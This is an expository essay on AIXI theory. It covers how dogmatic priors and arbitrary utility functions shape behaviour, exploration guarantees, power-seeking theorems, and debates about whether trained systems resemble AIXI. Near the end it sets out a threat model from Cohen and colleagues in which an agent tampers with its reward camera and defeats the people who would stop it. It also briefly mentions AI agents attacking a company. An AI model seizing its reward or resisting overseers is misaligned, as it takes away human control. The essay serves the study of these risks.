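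The triviality problem reappears here in an exact form, since every deterministic policy, including a rock's, gets the maximum score if the utility function may depend on the policy's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of the grid, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. Their score therefore relies on one of the restrictions above and has the same weaknesses. Everything looks goal-directed if the chosen variables record the actions, and a capable agent may get a low score if the variables omit what it wants.

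*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from such difficulties that no objective measure is possible, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their probability subjective and their definition of agency relative. But once an observer has chosen the variables and the permitted utility functions, the score is fixed. Anyone who measures how well the position of the cheese predicts the mouse's movements will get 0.19, or 0 for a mouse that ignores the cheese and tosses a coin.

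## Restricting the environments and the prior

A policy-matching utility depends only on the agent's record, so following the policy earns the highest possible utility in every environment. Removing environments from the agent's class doesn't change this. Suppose a robot knows exactly what lies behind the door of its room, so its class contains only one environment. It will still leave the door closed if its utility function rewards it for doing so.

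Restricting the environments can help only if the utility function is restricted too. When the reward is a fixed part of the percept, the agent's behaviour depends on which environments it considers and how much weight it gives them. The main danger in that case is a dogmatic prior, which could, for example, keep a robot indoors by predicting zero reward forever if it leaves.

### The search for a natural universal machine

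If one universal machine were the natural choice, nobody could defend a dogmatic prior by picking a strange machine. One could require that the chosen machine and a familiar one be able to simulate each other with short programs, but this requires first choosing the familiar machine. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) looked for a way to avoid that choice.

A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal machine, which therefore gives it a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A rigged machine can be built that prints the string if its program is the single bit 0, and passes the rest of the program to the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. The rigged machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half.

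The rigged machine can simulate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one, because the simulating program must contain the string. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to simulate, so a random walk among universal machines should rarely reach them.

Each step of the walk feeds the current machine one random bit. The walk then moves to whichever machine the current one behaves like after reading that bit, which may be the same machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. The walk goes from the rigged machine to the ordinary one in a single step, but getting back takes a specific sequence of about a million bits. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over the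 machines with these weights would give every string a probability that did not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

Müller proved that no such weights exist. His proof uses a machine that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block consists only of zeros, the machine turns into the ordinary machine. Otherwise it goes on to the next, longer block and becomes a machine that the walk has not visited before. The chance that this continues forever is

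$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots\approx 0.289.$$

So the walk has at least a 29 per cent chance of never returning. Since every universal machine can reach every other, this chance is enough to reduce each machine's long-run share to zero.

He also gives a second proof, which suggests that other methods will fail too. Any computable renaming of strings, such as exchanging zeros and ones, can be applied to everything a machine prints. The renamed machines simulate one another exactly as the originals do, so natural weights would have to treat a machine and its renamed version alike. Every string would then be as probable as each of its renamings. A string has infinitely many renamings, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities cannot add up to 1.

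A smaller set of machines can have natural weights, for example a set in which every machine turns into the same fixed machine whenever 0110 appears in its input. The walk then returns to that machine often enough for the shares to settle, and its share is at least 1/16. But someone has to choose the fixed machine and the four bits, and renaming the outputs gives another set that works equally well. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because strings have no natural names.

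A rule that rejected harmful machines might be enough for AIXI, even if it didn't pick out a unique one. Müller's proofs don't exclude such a rule, but they make it hard to justify one by symmetry. Suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1, and a prior assigns them equal probability after every history and action. Each action then has an expected reward of one half, so all policies tie, as they do under the indifference prior. AIXI can prefer one action to another only if its prior breaks this symmetry.

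*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more favourable to the universal prior, describing it as mathematically motivated from first principles and therefore not arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of giving shorter programs more weight, but it doesn't determine which machine to measure their length on.

### Environments without traps

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and removes the environments that make a dogmatic prior possible. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always reach any state from any other. Every mistake is therefore reversible, so one wrong action cannot lead to zero reward forever unless no reward was available in the first place.

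Leike and Hutter cite a theorem from Hutter's 2005 book about an agent whose class consists of these environments. If the agent's effective horizon grows without limit, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible value in the true environment. This holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that hold nearly all the remaining discount weight, say 99 per cent. With geometric discounting and $\gamma=0.9$, it is always 44 steps. With the weights $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, the total weight from step $t$ onwards is $1/t$, so the effective horizon at step $t$ is $99t$ steps, and the agent plans further ahead as it gets older.

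Suppose, for example, that a robot gets a reward of 0.5 at every step in its room. Another room, five steps away, gives a reward of either 1 or 0 at every step, and the robot gets no reward while walking. With $\gamma=0.9$, going there is worth $0.9^5\approx 0.59$ if the other room gives rewards. If it does not, the robot has to walk back, and the trip is worth only $0.5\times 0.9^{10}\approx 0.17$. The robot therefore goes only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the other room gives rewards. If it starts out 50 per cent sure, it stays where it is and never gets evidence that could change that estimate.

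With the growing horizon, ten wasted steps matter less and less:

| Step | Probability needed for a trip to be better than never going |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A trip eventually becomes worthwhile however small the robot's initial probability is, but the prior determines how long this takes. A robot that starts with a probability of one in a million will stay in its room for at least about ten million steps.

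The theorem follows from a more general one that Hutter proved in 2002. Suppose some policy $\sigma$ eventually does as well as possible in every environment of a class. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ has the highest average value under the current weights, so its average shortfall is no greater than that of $\sigma$:

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\left[V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu(h)\right]\le\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\left[V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\sigma}_\nu(h)\right].$$

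The right side goes to zero as the history grows, because in each environment either the shortfall of $\sigma$ goes to zero or the data drive the environment's weight to zero. No term on the left is negative, and the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment must also go to zero.

In ergodic environments with a growing horizon, a suitable policy $\sigma$ can alternate between trying everything and using what it has learned, spending longer and longer using what it has learned. No such policy exists for AIXI's full class of environments, so the theorem does not apply to that class.

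Traps also make it impossible to limit an agent's losses. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. An agent that always goes left loses all the available reward in the second environment. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the available reward on average in both.

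Researchers measure such losses by regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and what the best policy would have got from the start. In the example with two doors, regret grows in proportion to time, whatever the robot's policy. For ergodic environments, Leike reports a much better bound by Auer and colleagues. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret after $t$ steps is at most proportional to

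$$dS\sqrt{At},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how many steps it takes on average to get from one state to another. A run that is 100 times longer increases this bound only about tenfold, so the average loss per step falls towards zero.

The restriction excludes much of what AIXI was supposed to cover. An environment where a robot can fall down the stairs and break is not ergodic. The restriction also excludes an environment that responds to what the robot did a thousand steps ago, unless its current state records that action. Kim and Lee (2026) add in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that finite-state models cannot capture some environments that never stop changing. A smaller class that still contains traps would avoid some of these exclusions, but it would also allow dogmatic priors.

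### A horizon of one step

A dogmatic prior does not prevent an agent from succeeding at sequence prediction if the agent cares only about its next reward. Hutter proved that AIXI succeeds at this task with a constant horizon of one step, and Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it.

This is true of prediction but not of every task. Suppose the dogmatic policy is to keep pulling a lever that gives a reward with probability 0.3. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic prior keeps a weight of 0.091 on the old mixture and puts the rest on the prediction that the other lever gives no reward, even on the next pull. The expected reward from the other lever is therefore at most 0.091, so an agent with a horizon of one step keeps pulling the first.

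The agent also can't plan. It won't walk to a room where it knows there is a reward if the walk takes two steps. It has no reason to explore either, since information is useful only for later choices.

### Exploring more than AIXI does

A dogmatic prior does lasting harm because AIXI never tests it, so several researchers have designed agents that explore more. They judge these agents by asymptotic optimality, which compares an agent's value with the best value still achievable given its history.

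A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class, its shortfall

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

converges to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the shortfalls up to step $t$ converges to zero. Suppose the shortfall is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. The average over the first 1,024 steps is 11/1,024, or about 0.01, and it continues to fall. This policy is weakly optimal but not strongly optimal, because the shortfall keeps returning to 1.

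Neither definition depends on a prior, so a bad choice of machine cannot make a bad policy count as optimal. AIXI fails both tests in the class of all computable environments. Orseau showed in 2010 that it is not even weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal. In Kim and Lee's more precise statement, no deterministic policy can guarantee that its shortfall eventually stays below any given margin smaller than 1/4. Roughly, an environment may change at any time, so the agent must keep checking it. If the policy fixes the times of these checks, the opportunities in some environment will come at other times.

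BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds periods of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. It normally acts as AIXI would, but when the information it could expect to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, it spends one effective horizon gathering as much information as possible. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never stops exploring for good. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of universal machine.

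During these periods, BayesExp in effect stops maximising reward and pursues a different goal. It then resembles Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which are designed to seek surprise for its own sake. Wyeth and Hutter note that the general utility functions they consider include the goals of such agents.

Thompson sampling explores by acting on one hypothesis at a time. The agent draws an environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall converges to zero, even in environments that involve chance. If the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discount function meets some minor conditions, the agent's regret also grows more slowly than time.

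Thompson sampling eventually overcomes the robot's dogmatic prior, but takes longer when the prior is more extreme. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the old mixture has a weight of 0.091. If half of that weight belongs to environments in which opening the door is best, each draw has about a 4.5 per cent chance of making the robot open it, and the chance that the robot is still inside after 100 draws is only about 1 per cent. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that chance is about 95 per cent. AIXI with the same prior would stay inside forever.

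### Dangerous exploration and optimal behaviour in a trap

Exploration is dangerous if some warnings are true. Suppose the robot's room has a door to a garden and a staircase down which it would fall and break, and the robot's prior predicts zero reward forever beyond either. Only the warning about the staircase is true, but the robot has no evidence inside the room to tell the two apart, so an agent that is certain to test the false warning may well test the true one too. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

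Asymptotic optimality does not count this damage. Once the robot lies broken at the bottom of the stairs, it gets no reward whatever it does. Its own value and the best value still available are both zero, so it has no shortfall. Leike and Hutter point out that a policy can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps. Regret would count the reward lost by falling, but no agent can keep regret low in every environment that may contain traps.

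AIXI's reliance on its prior therefore harms it when the prior is dogmatic but protects it when the prior is right about the stairs. An engineer could build a reliable warning about stairs into the robot's prior, but that requires knowledge of the world, which a universal prior was meant to make unnecessary.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent research has also changed AIXI so that it predicts its own actions, mainly to model agents that are part of their environment. Catt and colleagues proposed one such agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has a mixture of policies it might follow as well as a mixture of environments. At each step, it estimates the reward each action would lead to if it then behaved as it predicts, and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

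*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that under suitable assumptions Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI, but it still has to explore enough to learn about its environment. Predicting its own actions would not free the robot from a dogmatic prior. If it expects to keep staying inside, it estimates the value of staying at 0.2 and of leaving at no more than 0.091.

In their work on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called Joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence produced by one program. The agent's actions then affect its beliefs about the environment, because hypotheses that predicted those actions gain weight. This can prevent the agent from learning even a very simple environment that repeats each action back as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, the total probability Joint AIXI gives the correct percepts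 falls to zero, while AIXI's ordinary mixture always gives them a probability of at least that environment's prior weight.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one solves the problem in deterministic environments. But both results allow an adversary to choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself, and they prove nothing about how its behaviour depends on the prior.

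In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent. For such an agent to learn, its prior must give positive weight to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent's own reasoning. They satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device.

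Their agents learn to predict one another consistently, and each agent's policy becomes nearly the best response to its own beliefs. This guarantee alone would not make the robot leave its room, because staying inside is the best response to a dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of universal machine can make AIXI's prior dogmatic, and they suggest improving AIXI's exploration with methods such as Thompson sampling.

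Kim and Lee do obtain a guarantee that holds for every prior with a grain of truth. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment and directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but occasionally chooses at random. For any margin $\varepsilon$, suitable settings ensure that its shortfall eventually stays below $\varepsilon$ in every environment that meets the condition. For $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 0.1, it may choose at random on at most one step in 1,000. Kim and Lee also show that Self-AIXI has a similar guarantee if it sometimes acts at random.

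In these results, the random actions reduce the dependence on the prior by making the agent keep testing its beliefs. Predicting its own actions or rewards alone would not do this. The random actions are also dangerous near the stairs. If the robot has ten actions and one of them makes it fall, a random choice every 1,000 steps will make it fall after 10,000 steps on average. Kim and Lee's guarantee still holds after the fall, because it compares the robot only with what a broken robot could achieve.

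### What each restriction excludes

All the entries below assume that the reward is fixed.

| Restriction or change | Behaviour it excludes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A single natural universal machine | Dogmatic behaviour, if the machine's prior were sound | No known way to choose the machine without another arbitrary choice |
| Ergodic environments and a growing horizon | Falling short of the best value forever | No traps, and possibly a very long wait before exploring |
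| A horizon of one step | Lasting failure at sequence prediction | No planning, and a dogmatic prior still works with levers |
| BayesExp | An average shortfall that never vanishes | Exploration that the agent itself expects to be ruinous |
| Thompson sampling | An expected shortfall that never vanishes | Possible entry into traps, and long delays under extreme priors |
| Predicting its own actions, without added exploration | No dogmatic policy, as far as anyone has proved | A prior that must include the agent itself |
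| Predicting its own actions or rewards, with random exploration | A shortfall that stays above a chosen margin | Random actions forever, including dangerous ones |

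## What AIXI can predict

An AIXI agent predicts its next percepts. Someone who knows an agent's utility function and universal machine can try to predict what it will do, and someone who knows neither can still ask what most such agents would do. The triviality objection doesn't affect the agent's own predictions, but it puts conditions on those that people make with the model.

### What the agent forecasts

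The universal mixture $\xi$ contains no utility function, so two AIXI agents with the same universal machine and opposite utilities assign the same probability to every next percept, given the same history and action. A utility function chosen to match a given policy can make an agent ignore what it has learned, but the agent still learns.

Suppose the true environment $\mu$ belongs to AIXI's class and never stops, and the agent follows some policy $\pi$, for whatever reason. The error of its forecast at step $t$ can be measured by the relative entropy

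$$D_t=\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\ln\frac{\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

This is zero when the forecast matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. If the forecast for any single percept is wrong by 0.1, $D_t$ is at least 0.02. The expected errors over the whole endless interaction have a finite sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[D_t]\le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

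The proof uses the same idea as the bound on mistakes in sequence prediction. The mixture $\xi$ contains $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the true probability of any sequence of percepts is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$ times its probability under $\xi$. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. This logarithm is the sum of the log ratios for the individual steps, and averaging each of those over the histories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ produce gives the expected error at that step. The expected errors therefore add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

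If the environment has a complexity of 100 bits, for example, the errors add up to at most 69.3. On average, the agent then gets some percept's probability wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 steps, however long it runs.

Forecasts of the distant future also improve. Hutter's theorem about the value of the agent's own policy is that, with probability 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0.$$

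Both results hold for any policy, including a bad one. But they concern only the policy the agent follows, because the averages are over histories that $\pi$ produces, and $D_t$ compares forecasts only for the action the agent took.

Suppose an agent always pulls the left of two levers. It considers two environments in which the left lever behaves the same, but the right lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Every pull multiplies the weights of both environments by the same number, so their ratio never changes. If the ratio starts at one to four, the agent's forecast probability of a reward from the right lever is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and it stays 0.26 even after a million pulls. If the agent kept returning to the right lever, those pulls would count towards the bound too, and the forecast would have to improve.

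A bad universal machine therefore does little harm to the forecasts that the theorem covers. The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$ keeps a twentieth of every old weight, which raises the bound on the total error by at most $\ln 20$, or about 3. But AIXI chooses an action by comparing forecasts for all of them, and the theorem guarantees accuracy only for the action it takes.

### Working out what a given agent will do

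If we know an agent's utility function and its universal machine, the definition of AIXI determines its actions, except when several are equally good. One defender of the model relied on this in an online discussion. The defender accepted that a suitable utility function can justify any action sequence, but thought this missed the point because, once we constrain the utility function, the mathematics lets us translate conclusions about an agent's preferences into conclusions about its actions, and vice versa.

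The defence is correct but incomplete. Newton's second law, which equates force with mass times acceleration, also fits any path if we can choose the force at every moment. It predicts a planet's motion only when combined with a law of gravity that we did not invent to fit that planet's path. Similarly, AIXI predicts behaviour if the utility function comes from a source other than that behaviour, such as a designer's specification.

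Such a prediction can be informative even though it follows from a definition. In the worked example with two environments and two pulls, the right-hand lever is more likely to give a reward on the first pull, but AIXI starts with the left-hand one because it learns more from pulling it. Someone who knew only that the agent seeks rewards could easily have guessed wrong.

The same example shows how much the prediction can depend on the prior. The agent began with a probability of 0.8 for $\nu_1$, the environment in which the right lever is better. The best first pull changes when this probability exceeds 64/79, or about 0.81:

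| Initial probability of $\nu_1$ | Value of starting left | Value of starting right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.8625 | 0.8500 |
| 0.82 | 0.8341 | 0.8463 |

Changing the probability from 0.80 to 0.82 multiplies the odds by 1.14, which corresponds to a difference of about a fifth of a bit in program length. Program lengths on two ordinary universal machines can easily differ by much more. So we need to know the exact machine to predict a close decision, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

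Other predictions are less sensitive to the prior. After the left lever gives a reward on the first pull, AIXI will pull it again as long as the initial odds in favour of $\nu_1$ were below about 21 to 1. They were 4 to 1 in the example, so a moderate change in the prior would not change this prediction. The model is most useful for conclusions that hold for a range of machines that someone is willing to defend.

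Translating from actions back to preferences requires more assumptions. Suppose an agent has one pull left, and we know that it expects the left lever to pay with probability 0.3 and the right with probability 0.4. It pulls left. If its utility is $x$ for a reward and $y$ for no reward, then

$$0.3x+0.7y\ge 0.4x+0.6y,$$

so $y\ge x$, and the agent does not prefer getting the reward. But if its utility may also depend on which lever it pulls, it may want the reward and simply like the left lever. In that case we have learned almost nothing.

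A utility function can predict an agent's behavior or only redescribe it, depending on where the function comes from. If we say that a robot stays in its room because its utility function rewards staying, we have only restated its policy, and we could do the same for any policy. If we infer a utility function from a hundred choices and use it to forecast the next one, we are making a prediction. But many utility functions fit those hundred choices and disagree about the next, and AIXI's definition does not specify which to use. Preferring simple ones is an additional assumption, and the forecast tests that assumption.

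### What most utility functions favour

An observer who does not know the utility function might still expect some behaviours to be more common than others. As Grace argues, a theory can be consistent with all behaviours and still make some of them more probable. But to get these probabilities from AIXI, we need a distribution over utility functions.

Alex Turner and colleagues have proved theorems of this kind since 2021. They call a state powerful if an agent can get high rewards from it for many reward functions, and they show that optimal agents tend to move towards such states. Their example uses the video game Pac-Man, but the same numbers apply to the robot and its door.

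Suppose the robot can stay in its room or leave, and then goes left or right. If it left the room, going left takes it to a garden and going right takes it to a workshop. If it stayed, neither movement has any effect. Its utility depends only on where it ends up. Assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three places in every possible order:

| Room | Garden | Workshop | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
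| 10 | 5 | 0 | Stay |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Stay |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Leave |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Leave |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Leave |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Leave |

Leaving is best in four of the six cases because more places are available outside. If a utility function makes staying the only best choice, swapping the values of the room and the garden makes leaving the only best choice. So does swapping the values of the room and the workshop. The two swaps always give different utility functions, since one puts the highest value in the garden and the other puts it in the workshop. Every utility function that favours staying therefore corresponds to two that favour leaving.

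Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one action leads to $n$ copies of the set of options that another action leads to, then at least $n$ times as many rearrangements of any utility function favour the first action as favour the second. With 500 copies, at least 99.8 per cent of the rearrangements that favour either action favour the first. In Pac-Man, staying alive leaves more game states reachable, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts at first.

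The agent need not be a perfect maximiser. A robot that tries to minimise utility also leaves in four of the six cases. One that picks at random among all places worth at least 3 is certain to leave in two cases and has an even chance of leaving in the other four, so it is never more likely to stay than to leave.

These theorems depend heavily on what utility functions can distinguish. If utility may depend on the whole history, the robot has four possible outcomes:

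- stay, then left
- stay, then right
- leave, then left
- leave, then right

Four different utilities can be assigned to these histories in 24 ways. In 12 of them the best history begins with staying, and in the other 12 it begins with leaving, so the tendency to leave has disappeared. The robot's surroundings have not changed, and moving left or right inside the room still has no effect on them. But the history now includes the movement, so staying leads to as many outcomes as leaving.

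The same thing happens in any deterministic environment that the agent knows, provided that the interaction never ends early. With $k$ actions and $m$ steps there are $k^m$ possible histories, and $k^{m-1}$ of them begin with each action. If we consider every way of ranking the histories by utility without ties, each first action is best in exactly $1/k$ of the rankings. The same argument applies at each later step. An action that ends the interaction is an exception. Fewer histories begin with it because no later actions follow, so counting histories favours survival. When percepts are random, the shares need not be exactly equal.

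Neither way of assigning utilities, to places or to whole histories, describes the goals of a system that people would build. A typical utility function over histories assigns a separate, unrelated number to each history, and two actions over 20 steps give more than a million histories. No engineer would write such a list, or choose the value of each place in a building independently and at random. Turner has acknowledged the possible objection that the rewards people provide do not come from the distributions in his theorems. He thought this mattered little, because the results were still informative about the pressures that optimisation creates.

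He is right that the swaps show why many goals favour keeping options open. But the theorems cannot show how likely a particular system is to behave this way without evidence about its goals. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares avoid the distribution by starting from a given utility function. They conclude that if more resources allow an agent to achieve strictly higher utility, an optimal agent will use them, even if this means burning what it finds in a region it does not care about. An agent whose utility function rewards only a particular series of twitches may have no use for more resources, in which case the result does not apply.

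Theorems about states are also hard to apply to AIXI, because its hypotheses have no states in common. We can apply the counting argument to percepts instead. If the robot's observations show where it is, staying leads to one sequence of observations and leaving leads to two, so the tendency to leave returns. If a camera also shows which way the robot tried to move, the tendency disappears again.

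### Agents that intervene in their own reward

Standard AIXI's reward is fixed as part of its percept, so we do not need to ask what most utility functions favour. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced agents of this kind would probably take control of their reward, with catastrophic results.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The number is always correct, which removes the familiar problem of judging whether the agent has done well.

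Even so, the agent has two explanations of its rewards. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. While nothing blocks the camera, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the agent cannot tell which is right from accurate predictions along its usual course of action. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

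Whether the test is worthwhile is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the box usually shows 0.5, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and the test costs it 0.1 of reward if the distal hypothesis is true. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the paper will earn the agent an extra 0.5 at every step, or 500 in total. The test is then worth trying as soon as the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above about one in 5,000. (These figures are invented.)

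If the test succeeds, the agent will have a reason to keep the paper in place and to stop the people who will want to remove it. It can always make its control of the camera a little more secure by using more energy and materials, which puts it in competition with people who need the same resources. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that people would probably lose.

The argument depends on several explicit assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings, and it must recognise when a test is worth running and then run it. Its prior must not strongly favour the distal hypothesis, and the test must sacrifice little reward under either hypothesis. The agent must also have a range of actions rich enough to seize control of its reward, and be able to defeat people who try to stop it.

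The assumption about the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$ predicts zero reward forever after anything covers the camera. The agent's expected average reward from the test is then at most 0.091, compared with 0.5 for leaving the camera alone, so it never runs the test. The argument's conclusion therefore does not follow from AIXI's definition alone. But to avoid the conclusion this way, someone would have to know how to give a real system such a prior, and Cohen and his colleagues think an advanced agent is unlikely to have a strong enough bias by accident.

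A shorter horizon also weakens the incentive. With the invented figures, an agent that cares only about its next reward will run the test only if it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above one sixth. Cohen and his colleagues mention short horizons as a possible way to avoid the conclusion, along with training systems to imitate people instead of maximising reward.

The argument has been extended to assistance games, in which an agent tries to help a person whose goals it has to infer. A critic found this extension unconvincing in a 2026 comment. The critic thought it strange to assume an extremely capable agent but a very crude way for the person to communicate. People learn what others want even though they know that all their information about others comes through their own senses. The critic also objected to ranking hypotheses by analogy with AIXI, since AIXI is not a solution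 to an assistance game.

The first point effectively answers any claim that an agent that understands its own sensors cannot learn what others want. It does not affect the original case, because the agent there has no aim beyond its reward and so has no reason to care what the number was meant to convey.

### Does training select for outcomes?

These conclusions apply to a built system only if it resembles the model in the relevant respects. In 2026, commenters resumed an old argument about this on a post in which Rohin Shah had claimed that maximising expected utility does not imply goal-directed behaviour.

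Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Shah's construction does not address how the argument for coherence works in practice. Strategies that go round in circles, such as paying a penny for each trade in a cycle of fruits, will get worse grades in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes. Evolution has acted on organisms in the same way, which is why most of them behave from day to day as if they ranked what they want. Training would eliminate preferences for circular trades, even though some utility function over histories values them. As a recent example, Yudkowsky cited an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

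Another participant replied that the argument for danger has two parts. The first, which still needs a reason, is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Shah's point was that the second part is not enough. Yudkowsky's remark about training supplies a reason for the first part, and the participant accepted that reason as legitimate. The remark therefore completes the argument without refuting Shah.

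The person who wrote this reply does not think AI is harmless. They expect, for several reasons, that powerful future systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but know of no theorem that guarantees it. That gap may be important for making such systems safe. The reply also criticises Yudkowsky's earlier writing for tending to take this focus on outcomes for granted.

To show that the missing premise matters, the same participant described a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market. None of them cares about finishing with a lot of pretend money, because they only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. The market would then be full of easy opportunities for profit, which a coherence argument would lead us to expect traders to remove. Someone replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, and that players who traded coherently would dominate the market.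 This is a good reply if at least a few players want money and the others cannot get more, but nobody in this class wants it. The disagreement is again about whether something selects for the outcome.

The dispute was partly about what "coherence arguments" means. One participant wanted the term to include arguments about what training selects, while another wanted to reserve it for what follows from assuming an agent that pursues outcomes. Under either definition, the claim about training is empirical and is not part of the theorem.

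Training also does less than Yudkowsky's wording suggests. It removes policies that get bad grades on the training tasks, but the policy-matching utility still fits whichever policy survives, so training does not rule out any utility functions over histories that fit the agent. If the grade depends only on how many coins an agent has at the end, an agent that pays for circular trades will do worse than one that does not. Training would not discourage an agent from always taking the left of two equally short corridors, because the habit loses it nothing.

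A goal and a habit that works equally well in training earn the same grades, so we can't tell from the grades what the agent will do in situations unlike its training. Habits are less likely to succeed when the training tasks are long and varied, which is a good reason to expect such training to produce agents that pursue outcomes. The strength of that reason depends on the tasks and on how the system generalises from them.

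### How far built systems resemble AIXI

AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation announced in July 2026, makes the broader claim that reinforcement learning agents that have long horizons and continue to learn will converge towards "some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. It plans to analyse risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then test both in agents built on language models. Because AIXI is so general, the organisation expects conclusions that survive these tests to remain valid for more capable systems.

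AIXI Labs acknowledges that the claim that agents would approach AIXI needs to be made more rigorous, and is unsure how they would do so or how close they would come. Cole Wyeth, one of its researchers, provisionally holds a more modest view, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to include the problems of aligning a superintelligence. The textbook alternative assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake, so it excludes the problem AIXI Labs considers central, which is how an agent should generalise when some mistakes are catastrophic and irreversible.

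The triviality result is that every deterministic policy is optimal for AIXI with a suitable utility function. If a version of AIXI may have any utility function, any agent that settles on a deterministic policy therefore converges to one. The claim that an agent converges to some version of AIXI has content only if it limits which utility functions and priors count, for example to discounted reward and a specified set of universal machines. Even then, it implies little about behaviour unless dogmatic priors are excluded.

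The critic of the argument about assistance games raised a different objection in a comment on the announcement. AIXI solves the problem of maximising reward given a history, and the critic doubted that advanced AI solves the same problem. Developers use reward as a signal to obtain the behaviour they want. In a simple computer game, maximising reward and obtaining that behaviour are the same problem, because the agent is too weak to cheat and a high score is what the developers want. In more complicated situations the two problems differ, and a method that ignores the purpose of the reward becomes less useful.

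According to the critic, developers deal with this fairly well by first training a model to predict large amounts of human-produced data, then using reinforcement learning in short episodes with a fairly secure source of reward. Short episodes are easier to judge, and the earlier training may make the results easier to anticipate. Developers may eventually use longer horizons, but only if they can still communicate what they want. The critic would find AIXI Labs's claim more convincing if someone described a series of agents, each better than the last at helping people, that ended with one as insensitive to the purpose of its reward as AIXI is.

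This demand is reasonable because it concerns the path from present systems to the ideal one, but it does not show that such a path is impossible. Developers have commercial reasons to want agents that can work longer without supervision, and a method of communication that works in short episodes may fail over long ones.

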